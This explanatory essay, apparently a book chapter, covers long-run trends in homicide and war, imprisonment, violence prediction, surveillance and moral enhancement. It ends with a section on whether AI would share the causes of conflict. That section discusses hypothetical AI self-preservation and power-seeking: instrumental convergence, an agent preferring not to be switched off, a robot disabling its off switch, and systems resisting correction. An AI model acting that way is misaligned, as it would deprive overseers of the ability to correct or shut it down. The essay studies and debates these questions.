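In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the 25 years since their previous visit. The city had about 40,000 people, so this was a rate of roughly 15 killings per 100,000 people a year. In two of the cases, the quarrel had started after a game of chess. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 such local estimates from more than 90 publications and combined them with modern national statistics. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gives these averages for Europe:

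| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Homicide declined at different times in different places. In the sixteenth century, the average rate had already fallen to about 7 in England but was still 47 in Italy. Sweden's rate began to fall around 1620 and had reached 1.3 by 1754. Italy's was still 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, but it fell to 1.7 by the end of the twentieth. Western Europe's homicide rate was lowest around 1950, then rose until the early 1990s.

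Early homicide figures are rough. Few usable English records survive from the late fourteenth to the mid-sixteenth century. Amsterdam's registers of dead bodies after 1666 describe the wounds but not the circumstances, so the historian counting homicides had to judge which deaths qualified. Some historians reject the claim of a steady decline in homicide because of problems like these.

Some of the errors make the decline look too small. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a trial, so early court records may miss most of the violence. Modern medicine makes the decline look too large, because doctors now save many people who would once have died of their wounds. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims survived for more than a day, and modern treatment could probably have saved most of them. But even if medicine had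 halved the medieval rate of 32, the result would still be more than ten times the twentieth-century average. The evidence for a large decline is therefore good, although the exact timing of the decline is uncertain.

Eisner found that the amount of violence had changed much more than the kinds of people who committed it. Over 800 years, women were rarely more than 15% of violent offenders, and men in their twenties were as prominent in early modern records as they are now. Much of the decline in violence came from men no longer killing each other in public quarrels. The upper classes, once as violent as everyone else, also largely gave up violence.

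One reason was that people lost respect for killing in defence of honour. In fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and went on to live a respectable life. By about 1530, the city had stopped accepting honour as an excuse. People still desired reputation, Hobbes's third cause of quarrel, but killing a man for an insult now damaged it.

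The sociologist Norbert Elias attributed the decline in violence to stronger states and growing trade, which rewarded people for controlling their tempers. But state coercion alone does not explain the record very well. Some Italian cities had a police officer for every 145 to 800 people and remained violent, while England became safer even though the crown had few armed men. Eisner thinks that trust in other people and in the legitimacy of the state explains the pattern better.

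The historian Randolph Roth found something similar in New England, where the homicide rate among European colonists fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. The sudden fall came as Protestant and racial solidarity grew among the colonists, while they were fighting Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king. It did not coincide with stronger courts or better policing. Loyalty within a group can therefore reduce violence among its members while making war with outsiders easier.

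Roth (2024), in *US Homicide in Historical Perspective*, argues that Americans kill each other more often when they lose faith in their government or feel alienated from their fellow citizens. When he wrote, the US homicide rate had risen from 4.9 per 100,000 in 2014 to 7.8. These explanations are hard to test because researchers can't observe the same country over the same period with a more trusted government.

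### Has war declined too?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence, including war, has declined over long periods. His evidence included falling homicide rates and the fact that the great powers had not fought each other directly for decades, after centuries of frequent wars. He attributed the decline to stronger states, trade and changes in people's values, among other causes, and did not claim that it was bound to continue.

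The figures have become much worse since he wrote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts a dispute involving a state as an armed conflict if fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. The previous release reported 61 for 2024. Thirteen of the 2025 conflicts were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Eight were between states, compared with two in 2023.

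Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or roughly 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide. This total includes about 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine and 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reported that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's provisional count for January to April 2026 was nearly double that of the same months in 2025.

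Annual deaths from organized violence can change very quickly, so a decline may soon reverse. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reported almost 75,600 deaths in 2019, the fewest since 2011. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) reported that the number reached 310,000 in 2022 and then halved to 154,000 in 2023. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports more battle deaths in the five years to 2025 than in the previous twenty.

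Sudden changes in the number of deaths make war much harder to study than homicide. A city of a million people with a homicide rate of 10 per 100,000 has about 100 killings a year, and chance usually moves this number by only about 10 up or down. A few years of records are therefore enough to show a large change. But a single war can kill more people than all the other wars of its century, so average war deaths depend heavily on whether the period studied includes such a war.

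Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this objection to Pinker's claim in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), using data on wars over the past 2,000 years. They found that very large wars are rare, but not nearly rare enough to ignore. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a war killing more than *x* people is proportional to 1/√*x*. A war 100 times as deadly would then be only 10 times as rare, and the few largest wars would account for most of the deaths. The average for a period without one of them would be far too low. Cirillo and Taleb calculated that the true average death toll was considerably higher than the recorded average. They also found no clear trend in the time between large wars.

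For the same reason, a long peace is weak evidence that war has become less likely. Suppose that wars killing more than 10 million people break out at random, about once a century. The chance of going 80 years without one is *e*<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 45%. If the rate had halved after 1945, the chance would be *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67%. So the peace since 1945 is only about one and a half times as likely if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. At the old rate, the chance of a gap without such a war falls below 5% only after about 300 years.

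This doesn't show that the danger is unchanged. Pinker replied that he had discussed the risk of very large wars and had never claimed that another was impossible. Evidence about the causes of peace can also give us reason to think the risk has fallen when counting wars can't, just as a driver who has repaired his brakes has reason to feel safer without waiting years to see whether he crashes. But historians and political scientists disagree about which causes matter and how lasting they are, so this argument is less certain than the homicide record.

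In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied separately how often states use force against each other and how deadly their wars become. After adjusting for the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, he found no general decline in the use of force between 1815 and the end of the Cold War. States used force less often after that, but he found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to grow into catastrophes. He thought the frequency of war depended largely on international orders, groups of states that accept common rules. States within an order tend to keep the peace with each other, while rival orders are more likely to fight.

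### From human groups to AI

Studies suggest that people readily take sides, sometimes over nothing more than a label, but that how often they kill each other depends heavily on their institutions and on what their neighbours will tolerate. Political systems also seem to matter. According to *Political violence in democracies* (2025), researchers widely accept that democracies have less political violence than autocracies, although they have often overlooked the violence that democracies do have. Violence can fall even if people's aims remain incompatible, as in Zurich, where butchers presumably still insult each other but no longer expect judges to excuse a stabbing.

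The implications for AI are much less clear. Language models did not evolve through fights between bands of foragers, but they may have learned in-group favouritism from human writing, and researchers can test for it by running minimal-group experiments on AI agents. We cannot infer from the homicide record that courts and public opinion would restrain an AI system, because they worked on people who feared prison or disgrace.

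The decline in homicide also took centuries, so countries had time to change their laws and customs. If AI shifted power between states within a few years, they might face Powell's commitment problem before they could build institutions to deal with it. We can infer little from past wars about how likely states would be to fight in that situation, or how many people such a war would kill.

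## Restraining or isolating dangerous people

If a small number of people commit most violence, a society could become much safer by isolating them, without changing what anybody else wants. Criminologists call this *incapacitation*, preventing crime by physically confining people who would otherwise commit it. Prisons do this to people who have already broken the law. Some writers propose going further by screening leaders for cruelty, monitoring the whole population, or using drugs to change people's moral dispositions.

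### How concentrated violence is

In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used Sweden's national registers, which cover nearly everyone born in the country, to count convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004 among 2,393,765 people born between 1958 and 1980. The crimes included threats, assault, robbery and murder, but not sexual offences. Of these people, 3.9% had at least one such conviction. The 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of the convictions, and those with 11 or more, about one person in 850, accounted for a fifth.

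Nine in ten of the offenders were men. Persistent offenders had often started young, and many abused drugs or alcohol. Of those with 11 or more convictions, 60% had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with under 2% of similar people with no violent convictions.

This is weaker evidence for isolation than it seems, because the 1% were identified with hindsight. A court sees each person one conviction at a time. Of the people with one violent conviction, 44% had a second; of those with two, 59% had a third; and of those with three, 68% had a fourth. If Sweden had permanently isolated everyone at their third violent conviction, about a third of them would never have had a fourth.

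Falk and colleagues estimate that stopping every violent career at the third conviction would have prevented 53% of all violent convictions. But their figure includes the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth, which the policy would have come too late to prevent. Subtracting those leaves 75,142 of the 234,383 convictions, or 32%. That is still a large reduction for a policy affecting 1% of the population. Most of the remaining violence would have come from people with one or two convictions, and Falk and colleagues note that first offences are especially hard to predict.

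Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence. The police may find it easier to catch people they already know, which would make violence look more concentrated than it is. But the most violent people spent some of these years in prison, where they had fewer chances to attack anyone outside. Falk and colleagues add that violence may be less concentrated in countries that have more of it.

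### When Italy emptied its prisons

In 2006, Italy's prisons held about 30% more people than they had room for. Parliament passed a pardon that took three years off most sentences, and the number of prisoners fell by 21,863, or 36%, between August and September. The timing of the releases depended on a vote about overcrowding, so any sudden jump in crime that September was probably due to them. In *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, Buonanno and Raphael (2013) looked for such a jump.

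They found one, and estimated that each year a person spent in prison had prevented 14 to 18 reported crimes. Most of these were thefts, which rose by about a fifth of their usual level, while robberies rose by about a third. For other non-sexual violence, the estimates ranged from a fall of 3.2 crimes per 100,000 people a month to a rise of 1.5, compared with an average of 29, and were at best marginally significant.

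The pardon excluded the prisoners Italy considered most dangerous, those convicted of organised crime, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. The people it released also had a reason not to reoffend, because anyone who committed a serious new offence within five years would serve the rest of their old sentence on top of the new one. The result is therefore evidence about ordinary prisoners, most of whom were more of a danger to property than to life.

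A more selective Dutch law of 2001 let judges imprison the most prolific offenders for about two years instead of two months. These offenders had an average of 31 previous convictions, and in a survey they admitted to an average of 256 crimes a year, mostly to pay for drugs. *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation* (Vollaard, 2013) compared 31 cities that started using the law at different times and found that it reduced theft by 25%.

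*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that the law had no visible effect on violent crime. The ten cities that first used the law might have been chosen during a temporary crime wave that would have passed anyway. Roodman doubted that this could explain the whole decline in theft, because theft in those cities had not risen enough beforehand.

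Imprisoning more people prevents fewer crimes per prisoner, because the courts imprison the most active thieves first. For the prolific offenders, a year in prison prevented about 44 thefts and similar crimes. For Dutch people imprisoned for the first time, *The Incapacitation Effect of First-Time Imprisonment* (2013) estimates that a year prevented only 2.0 to 2.5 recorded offences. Even carefully selecting whom to imprison may not be worth the money. In *Selectively Incapacitating Frequent Offenders*, Nieuwbeerta simulated Dutch criminal careers and found that imprisonment typically cost more than the prevented crimes would have.

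Prisons may still prevent killings, but murder is so rare that studies of this kind can hardly measure the effect. When Roodman reanalysed data from the US state of Georgia, he estimated that a year of imprisonment prevented 0.0023 murders, with a standard error almost four times as large. The data are therefore consistent with imprisonment saving many lives or none.

### After release

Most prisoners eventually get out, and prison may have made them more or less likely to commit crimes. Roodman reviewed about three dozen studies of imprisonment and crime and could rerun the analysis in eight. He found significant problems in seven of the eight and substantially reinterpreted four, so the published evidence is weaker than it appears.

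One study he found convincing followed some 40,000 young people who appeared in Chicago's juvenile courts. Chance largely determined which judge they got, and some judges were much stricter than others, so the researchers could compare similar young people who received different treatment. Detention lasted only 42 days on average, but it raised a young person's chance of entering an adult prison by age 25 by 23 percentage points, and of entering one for a violent crime by 15 points. Detention also made them less likely to finish school, which may partly explain these increases.

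A study in Washington State found the opposite. Juveniles who received at least 15 weeks in an institution were about a third less likely to return to court on any given day than those with milder sentences. Roodman couldn't explain the conflict between the two studies, but thought the evidence as a whole pointed to harmful effects. He estimated that in the United States these effects roughly cancel out the crimes that prison prevents, so imprisoning somewhat more or fewer people would make no difference to crime outside prison.

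He cautioned that this is uncertain and doesn't mean a country could close its prisons without an increase in crime. The estimate also applies to a country that had 673 prisoners per 100,000 people in 2015, while Italy had 103 before the pardon. A country that imprisons few people is more likely to have imprisoned those who would do the most harm. Most of these studies also leave out crimes that prisoners commit against each other, so part of the apparent reduction in violence may be violence that now happens inside prisons.

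### El Salvador's mass detention

El Salvador has tried isolation on a much larger scale. On 27 March 2022, after a surge in gang killings, President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency that lets the police arrest people without a warrant. Infobae's *El Salvador acumula 39 días sin homicidios en los primeros meses* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the authorities had extended the emergency 47 times and arrested more than 91,000 people. The government says it has released about 8,000 of them as innocent. The remaining 83,000 or so are about 1.4% of a population of roughly six million. That is twice the American imprisonment rate of 2015, and it excludes anyone who was already in prison.

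Infobae's *El Salvador experimenta descenso sostenido en homicidios durante la última década* (2026) gives these official counts:

| Year | Homicides |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 |
| 2019 | 2,398 |
| 2022 | 496 |
| 2023 | 154 |
| 2024 | 114 |
| 2025 | 82 |

El Salvador's homicide rate fell from 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.3 in 2025, according to Estado de Minas' *Homicídios em El Salvador caem para seu nível mais baixo, segundo governo* (2026). The police recorded seven killings in the first 46 days of 2026.

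About two-thirds of the fall in killings since 2015 had happened by 2019, three years before the emergency, so mass detention cannot explain all of it. Some of the later decline may have come from bargaining. In December 2021, the US Treasury accused Bukele's government of secretly negotiating with gang leaders to keep killings down, which he denied. But killings fell by another five-sixths between 2022 and 2025, when many gang members were in prison, and their absence very likely contributed.

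Italy's pardon mostly released thieves. El Salvador was detaining members of gangs that murdered people who refused to pay them and, by Bukele's account, controlled 80% of the country. Isolation can plausibly prevent far more killings when an organisation commits them and the state removes most of its members at once, leaving few people to replace them.

Amnesty International has counted 470 deaths in custody in El Salvador and accuses the government of crimes against humanity (Mateos, 2026, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). By August, the Salvadoran legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted 554. It says that 94% of the dead had no ties to gangs and that the true number of deaths could be above a thousand (Buitrago, 2026, *Régimen de excepción de Bukele*).

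For comparison, the government recorded 350 homicides nationwide from 2023 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and some prisoners will have died of illnesses that would have killed them anyway. Still, the official homicide rate is a very incomplete measure of how much safer Salvadorans have become, because it omits the danger to anyone the police might arrest by mistake.

Bukele has said that 90% of the killings in 2025 came from domestic violence or drunken fights between friends, and that "you can't put a police officer in every home". If he is right, most of the remaining killers would not have been on any list of gang members.

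### Finding dangerous people in advance

The state could prevent more violence if it could identify dangerous people before they hurt anyone. But serious violence is rare, so even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly harmless people.

In a population of 100,000 where 1% will be seriously violent, a test that catches 80% of those 1,000 people will flag 800 and miss 200. If it clears 90% of the other 99,000, it will wrongly flag the remaining 9,900. Only 7.5% of the 10,700 people flagged would have been violent. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test would have to clear more than 99% of harmless people.

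The same test does much better in a group where violence is common. Among 1,000 people with long criminal records, 300 of whom will be violent again, it would flag 240 correctly and 70 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the people it flagged would be dangerous. This is why a criminal record is more useful than a test given to everyone for deciding how closely to watch somebody.

The tools that courts and hospitals used were less accurate than the one in this example. In a 2012 review in the *BMJ*, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results for 24,827 people. Tools for predicting violence rated about 92% of the people who went on to be violent as moderate or high risk, but they rated only 36% of the rest as low risk. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% were later violent. That figure was so high only because most people in these studies were already offenders or psychiatric patients.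 The tools were much better at identifying people who were safe, since 91% of those rated low risk were not violent afterwards.

More complicated software hasn't necessarily predicted reoffending more accurately. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its predictions were correct about 65% of the time. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, did about as well, and so did a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

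Governments are still trying to predict who will become violent. In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a project, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, that used police and probation records to look for people at risk of killing. Statewatch said the records included victims of crime and details of people's mental health. The ministry replied that it used data only on people with convictions, and that the project was purely research.

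Homicide is particularly hard to predict. England and Wales have about one killing a year for every 100,000 people, so the test in the example would flag about 10,000 people to find, at best, one killer. Even among 100,000 people at twenty times the average risk, it would flag 16 future killers along with nearly 10,000 other people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, but it allows tools that help a human assess facts linked to an actual crime.

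How much a test's errors matter depends on what happens to the people it flags. It may be reasonable to offer ten people drug treatment to reach the one who would have been violent, but not to imprison all ten. Falk and colleagues similarly find it easier to justify restricting people who have already committed several violent crimes than people who only seem likely to commit them.

### Screening people who seek power

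Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep dangerous people out of high office, where they could do far more harm than they could alone, for example by starting a war. They define four *malevolent traits*: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain) and sadism (taking pleasure in suffering). Mild forms of these traits are common. Their proposal concerns people who have at least some of them to an extreme degree, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao apparently did.

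Althaus and Baumann suspect that dangerous people are overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and are willing to deceive others to get it. Once in office, they would be more inclined to take risks and make threats, and less willing to compromise. They could be among the leaders Fearon left out of his model, who benefit from wars that harm their own countries. Advanced AI could make the danger permanent, because a dictator with obedient machines and the technology to live indefinitely might never lose power.

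Althaus and Baumann propose developing cheat-proof tests for psychopathy and other dangerous traits. Psychologists mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, in which a clever, manipulative candidate can lie. One of their suggestions is to ask candidates' colleagues and former associates instead. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy also comes from studying prisoners, who may be the impulsive ones who got caught, whereas Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have enough self-control to seem kind.

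False positives are less of a problem among political leaders than in the general population. Suppose that 20 of the world's roughly 200 heads of government had extreme malevolent traits. The test from the earlier example would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 18 others, so nearly half of the flagged leaders would be malevolent. A wrongly flagged politician would also lose a job rather than his freedom. But no existing test comes close to this accuracy on people trying hard to beat it.

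Personality may not explain the catastrophes. Dictators come to power in countries with unstable politics and extreme ideologies, and a gentler man in Hitler's position might still have led Germany into war. Historians may also find cruelty in a leader's character because they already know what he did. Althaus and Baumann accept that both points weaken their evidence, but they reply that individuals still make a difference, especially where nobody can overrule them. Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, for example, pursued relatively beneficial policies in autocratic systems.

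Assassination attempts offer a better test, because luck often decides whether they succeed. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared attempts since 1875 that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy when an autocrat was killed than when he survived. The effects on war were weaker. Leaders' deaths seemed to intensify small conflicts but may have helped to end large ones. So removing a leader can change how a country is governed, but it doesn't reliably bring peace.

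Screening also requires somebody to run the test and enforce its result. A dictator who controls the courts won't submit to it, and he could use it against his rivals. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that few doctors elsewhere recognised, and the state confined many of the dissidents in hospitals. Screening is therefore most useful in countries with independent institutions, where voters, courts and parties can already remove a bad leader without it. It may be more practical for companies that develop powerful technology, whose boards could interview a candidate's former colleagues before appointing a chief executive.

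### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more radical proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity might one day draw one that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not such an invention, because they need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven, some people would have, and cities could not have survived.

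If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and catching them after an attack would be too late. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need *preventive policing*, the ability to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor continuously. When the software detected something suspicious, an official would look at the recording and decide whether to intervene.

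Such a system might be able to handle many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms worldwide, which about 17,000 officials could review at ten minutes each. A flagged person might never notice, unlike someone imprisoned because of a prediction. It is much harder to know whether the software would recognise a real plot, because plotters would learn to hide what they were doing and there would be few real examples to learn from.

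The danger of such a system comes from those who control it. A state that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop one from organising a strike or an election campaign. Bostrom acknowledges that this could make tyranny more likely and harder to escape. He argues that if a technology let anyone destroy a city, the alternatives to surveillance could be worse, but he doesn't claim that the world is in this position now. He also imagines ways to limit abuse, such as software that hides private details and constant monitoring of the officials themselves.

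The strength of this argument depends on whether such a technology exists or is likely to. If it does not, the world would accept a permanent risk of tyranny to guard against something that may never happen. A government that wanted the surveillance for other reasons would also have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and citizens couldn't easily check its claims, because publishing the details of an easily made weapon would help people make it.

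### Changing people instead of confining them

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality has fallen behind human power. People evolved to care about their relatives and a few companions, and they are less moved by strangers or by events decades away. That mattered less when a person could kill only a few others. Technology has now made it much easier to cause harm on a huge scale, and moral education works slowly. Persson and Savulescu therefore want scientists to look for biological means of *moral enhancement*, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

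The philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which there is no merit in doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already much kinder than others, and that nobody thinks the kinder people are less free. Someone who finds torture unthinkable still chooses how to act, and does so for reasons. This seems a good defense of a drug that makes people care more about others, but not of a device that blocks a violent act regardless of what the person wants.

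A more practical difficulty is knowing what to enhance. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between parents and children, once looked promising. In a 2010 experiment, the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues gave it to men through a nasal spray. The men became more generous to their own group, and more willing to act against a rival group that threatened it. Other researchers have since questioned many of the results from oxytocin sprays. But if De Dreu's team was right, a drug that made people care more about those around them could make some wars easier to fight, as the combination of altruism and hostility did in Choi and Bowles's simulation. Persson and Savulescu want a stronger sense of justice as well as more altruism, but no known drug strengthens people's sense of justice.

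The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it. If it is compulsory, officials with the same moral limitations as everyone else will decide what counts as good character. A government might also worry that if it made its citizens gentler, a neighbouring country would take advantage, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to go first. Althaus and Baumann discuss selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies if people ever use genetic technology to have highly intelligent children. They warn that this would need extreme caution because it could cause unintended harm.

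### What AI would add

Surveillance used to require many people. There are 168 hours in a week, so watching one person continuously takes at least four full-time observers, and watching 1% of a country of ten million would take over 400,000. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers for a population of 16 million, and still could not listen to everyone. Software that can transcribe conversations, recognise faces and summarise a day's recordings would remove the need for most of these people.

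Cheaper monitoring could replace some imprisonment with supervised release. In Buenos Aires, offenders released with electronic tags later committed fewer crimes than those who had stayed in prison, according to a study Roodman reviewed. American trials large enough to be informative found that closely supervised release did not lead to more crime than prison. If AI made such supervision cheaper and more reliable, a state could restrain more dangerous people without exposing them to prison violence or cutting them off from work. Public opinion may be the larger obstacle. Argentina ended its programme after one tagged man murdered a family of four, even though the programme seemed to be reducing crime overall.

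AI might also improve prediction by finding patterns in records too large for any person to read. But false alarms would remain a problem because violent people are rare. Suppose AI halved both kinds of error in the earlier example, so that the test caught 90% of the violent people and cleared 95% of the others. It would then flag 900 violent people and 4,950 harmless ones, so 85% of those flagged would still be harmless.

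More data cannot correct some of the remaining errors, because many violent acts depend on chance meetings, drink or unplanned arguments. The data can also mislead. If the police search one neighbourhood more often than another, they will record more crimes there, and a system trained on their records may recommend searching it even more.

The benefits of these tools depend on who decides what counts as dangerous. El Salvador's government arrested tens of thousands of people on suspicion using ordinary police work. AI would let a government choose whom to arrest far more precisely, so that it could target a group such as everyone who had criticised it in private. Past rulers needed many police officers and informers, some of whom refused orders or warned the people they were watching. A ruler who relied on software would depend less on their cooperation.

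A government could promise to use the system only against violent people, but this is another commitment problem because a later government could change the rules once the cameras are in place. The people best placed to resist would then be the easiest to find. Independent courts and public audits can make the promise more credible, but only if the government cannot dismiss the judges and auditors, and better software would not stop it from doing so.

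### Wars fought by ordinary people

Isolating violent individuals could save many lives. Falk and colleagues cite an estimate that homicide killed about half a million people worldwide in 2000, almost twice as many as war did. But isolating these individuals would probably do little to prevent wars, because most people who fight in wars are not unusually violent. Imprisoning all of Sweden's persistent offenders, for example, would not have made its army much smaller.

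States can also go to war without malevolent leaders. In the two-year example based on Powell's work, B attacks because A is growing stronger and cannot promise to be moderate later. Kinder leaders on both sides would help only if each government could be sure that the other's leader was kind and that his successors would be too. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many wars and atrocities would happen without malevolent leaders. Bostrom proposes preventive policing against individuals and small groups, but thinks that dangers from states would require some form of effective global governance.

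Ordinary people can also commit atrocities. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, but told the older men they could step out if they did not feel able to do it. About a dozen did at first. The battalion killed some 1,500 people that day, though more of the men found ways to avoid shooting as the massacre went on.

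Browning attributed this largely to deference to authority and the men's reluctance to leave the unpleasant work to their comrades. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, thought that hatred of Jews explained much more. Neither explanation requires the men to have been psychopaths. A test for callousness or a search of criminal records would have missed most of them, and most screening programmes would count loyalty to comrades in a person's favour.

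## Arguments that AI would escape or share the causes of conflict

### The drive to dominate

The policemen at Józefów killed out of deference, loyalty or hatred, and a machine might have none of these motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire for power. The two went together among our ancestors because clever primates rose in rank and left more offspring. But intelligence only helps an animal get what it wants, and natural selection determined what it wants. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a desire for power.

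They add that the desire for dominance varies even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same argument four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also expected engineers to build safeguards into AI as they do into table saws, and thought slow progress would give them plenty of time. Progress has since been much faster than he expected, which weakens his point about safeguards but not his point about motives.

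If these writers are right, AI would lack any hostility to outsiders that evolved in bands of foragers. It would also lack the desire for glory, one of the three reasons to fight that Hobbes identified. But it could still have the other two, competition and distrust, without an instinct for either.

People select AI systems by keeping the ones that work or sell and discarding the rest. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this selection would favour selfish systems, much as natural selection does. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the process is more like dog breeding, because people decide which traits to keep and can choose docility. They accept that AI systems could become very dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human supervision.

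### Why almost any goal could lead to a quarrel

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even an AI system with harmless goals could do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One example is a tendency to improve themselves.

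Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not determine goals. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach, and an AI might be less like us than an alien that had evolved. But Bostrom argues that nearly any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay in existence, keep the same goal and gather resources. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. An agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone turns it off. A modest goal might not prevent this, because an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck that it had made 32, if using them had no downside for it.

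A simple example shows why this might be common. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest. It will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021, for agents that choose perfectly in simplified worlds. But developers don't pick goals at random, and real systems don't choose perfectly.

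Stuart Russell's example of a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee follows the same reasoning. LeCun and Zador responded to it in an online exchange with Russell and others, the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun said the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. He added that if the safeguards failed, people could change the robot's objective directly, which they cannot do with a child or a criminal, or build a second machine to stop it. Zador thought attacking people would be a bad plan for the robot because they would retaliate.

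Russell replied that designers give machines the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why it had needed to stop. The company had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could answer that Facebook noticed and corrected the mistake, but Facebook's software did not resist the correction, and Russell was worried about systems that would.

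The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. Omohundro also thought careful design could prevent the drives he described. The sides differ on how difficult that design is and whether companies will take the trouble. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the 2019 exchange discussed the right question, which is how likely it is that power-seeking would be an AI's best policy, or that training would produce it.

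Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that agents' aims would clash, that does not explain why the agents would end up in a destructive conflict. An agent that wants resources also has reason not to waste them in a fight. Bostrom notes that his conclusions may need important qualifications when an agent faces rivals of similar power.

### What models may learn from human writing

Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with humanlike values. Language models have made this less obvious, because to predict the next words in a divorce filing, a war memoir or an argument between football fans, a model has to learn how people in those situations tend to behave. Later training as a helpful assistant may not remove all of these patterns, so a model that never evolved in a tribe could still repeat them when it negotiates on someone's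 behalf.

It is only a hypothesis that AI trained on human writing would learn to act as people do in conflicts. A model may be able to write a convincing threat without making threats to get something, just as a novelist can write about a murderer without being one. Human writing also contains apologies, peace treaties and advice on ending feuds, so a model could equally learn how to settle disputes.

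Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes another way AI could pick up human faults. A system that learns what people want by observing their behaviour may mistake their biases for their wishes. Suppose the farmer rejects a fair offer because he is angry. His agent might conclude that he would really rather go to court than accept it, and hold out for terms he would have dropped by the next morning.

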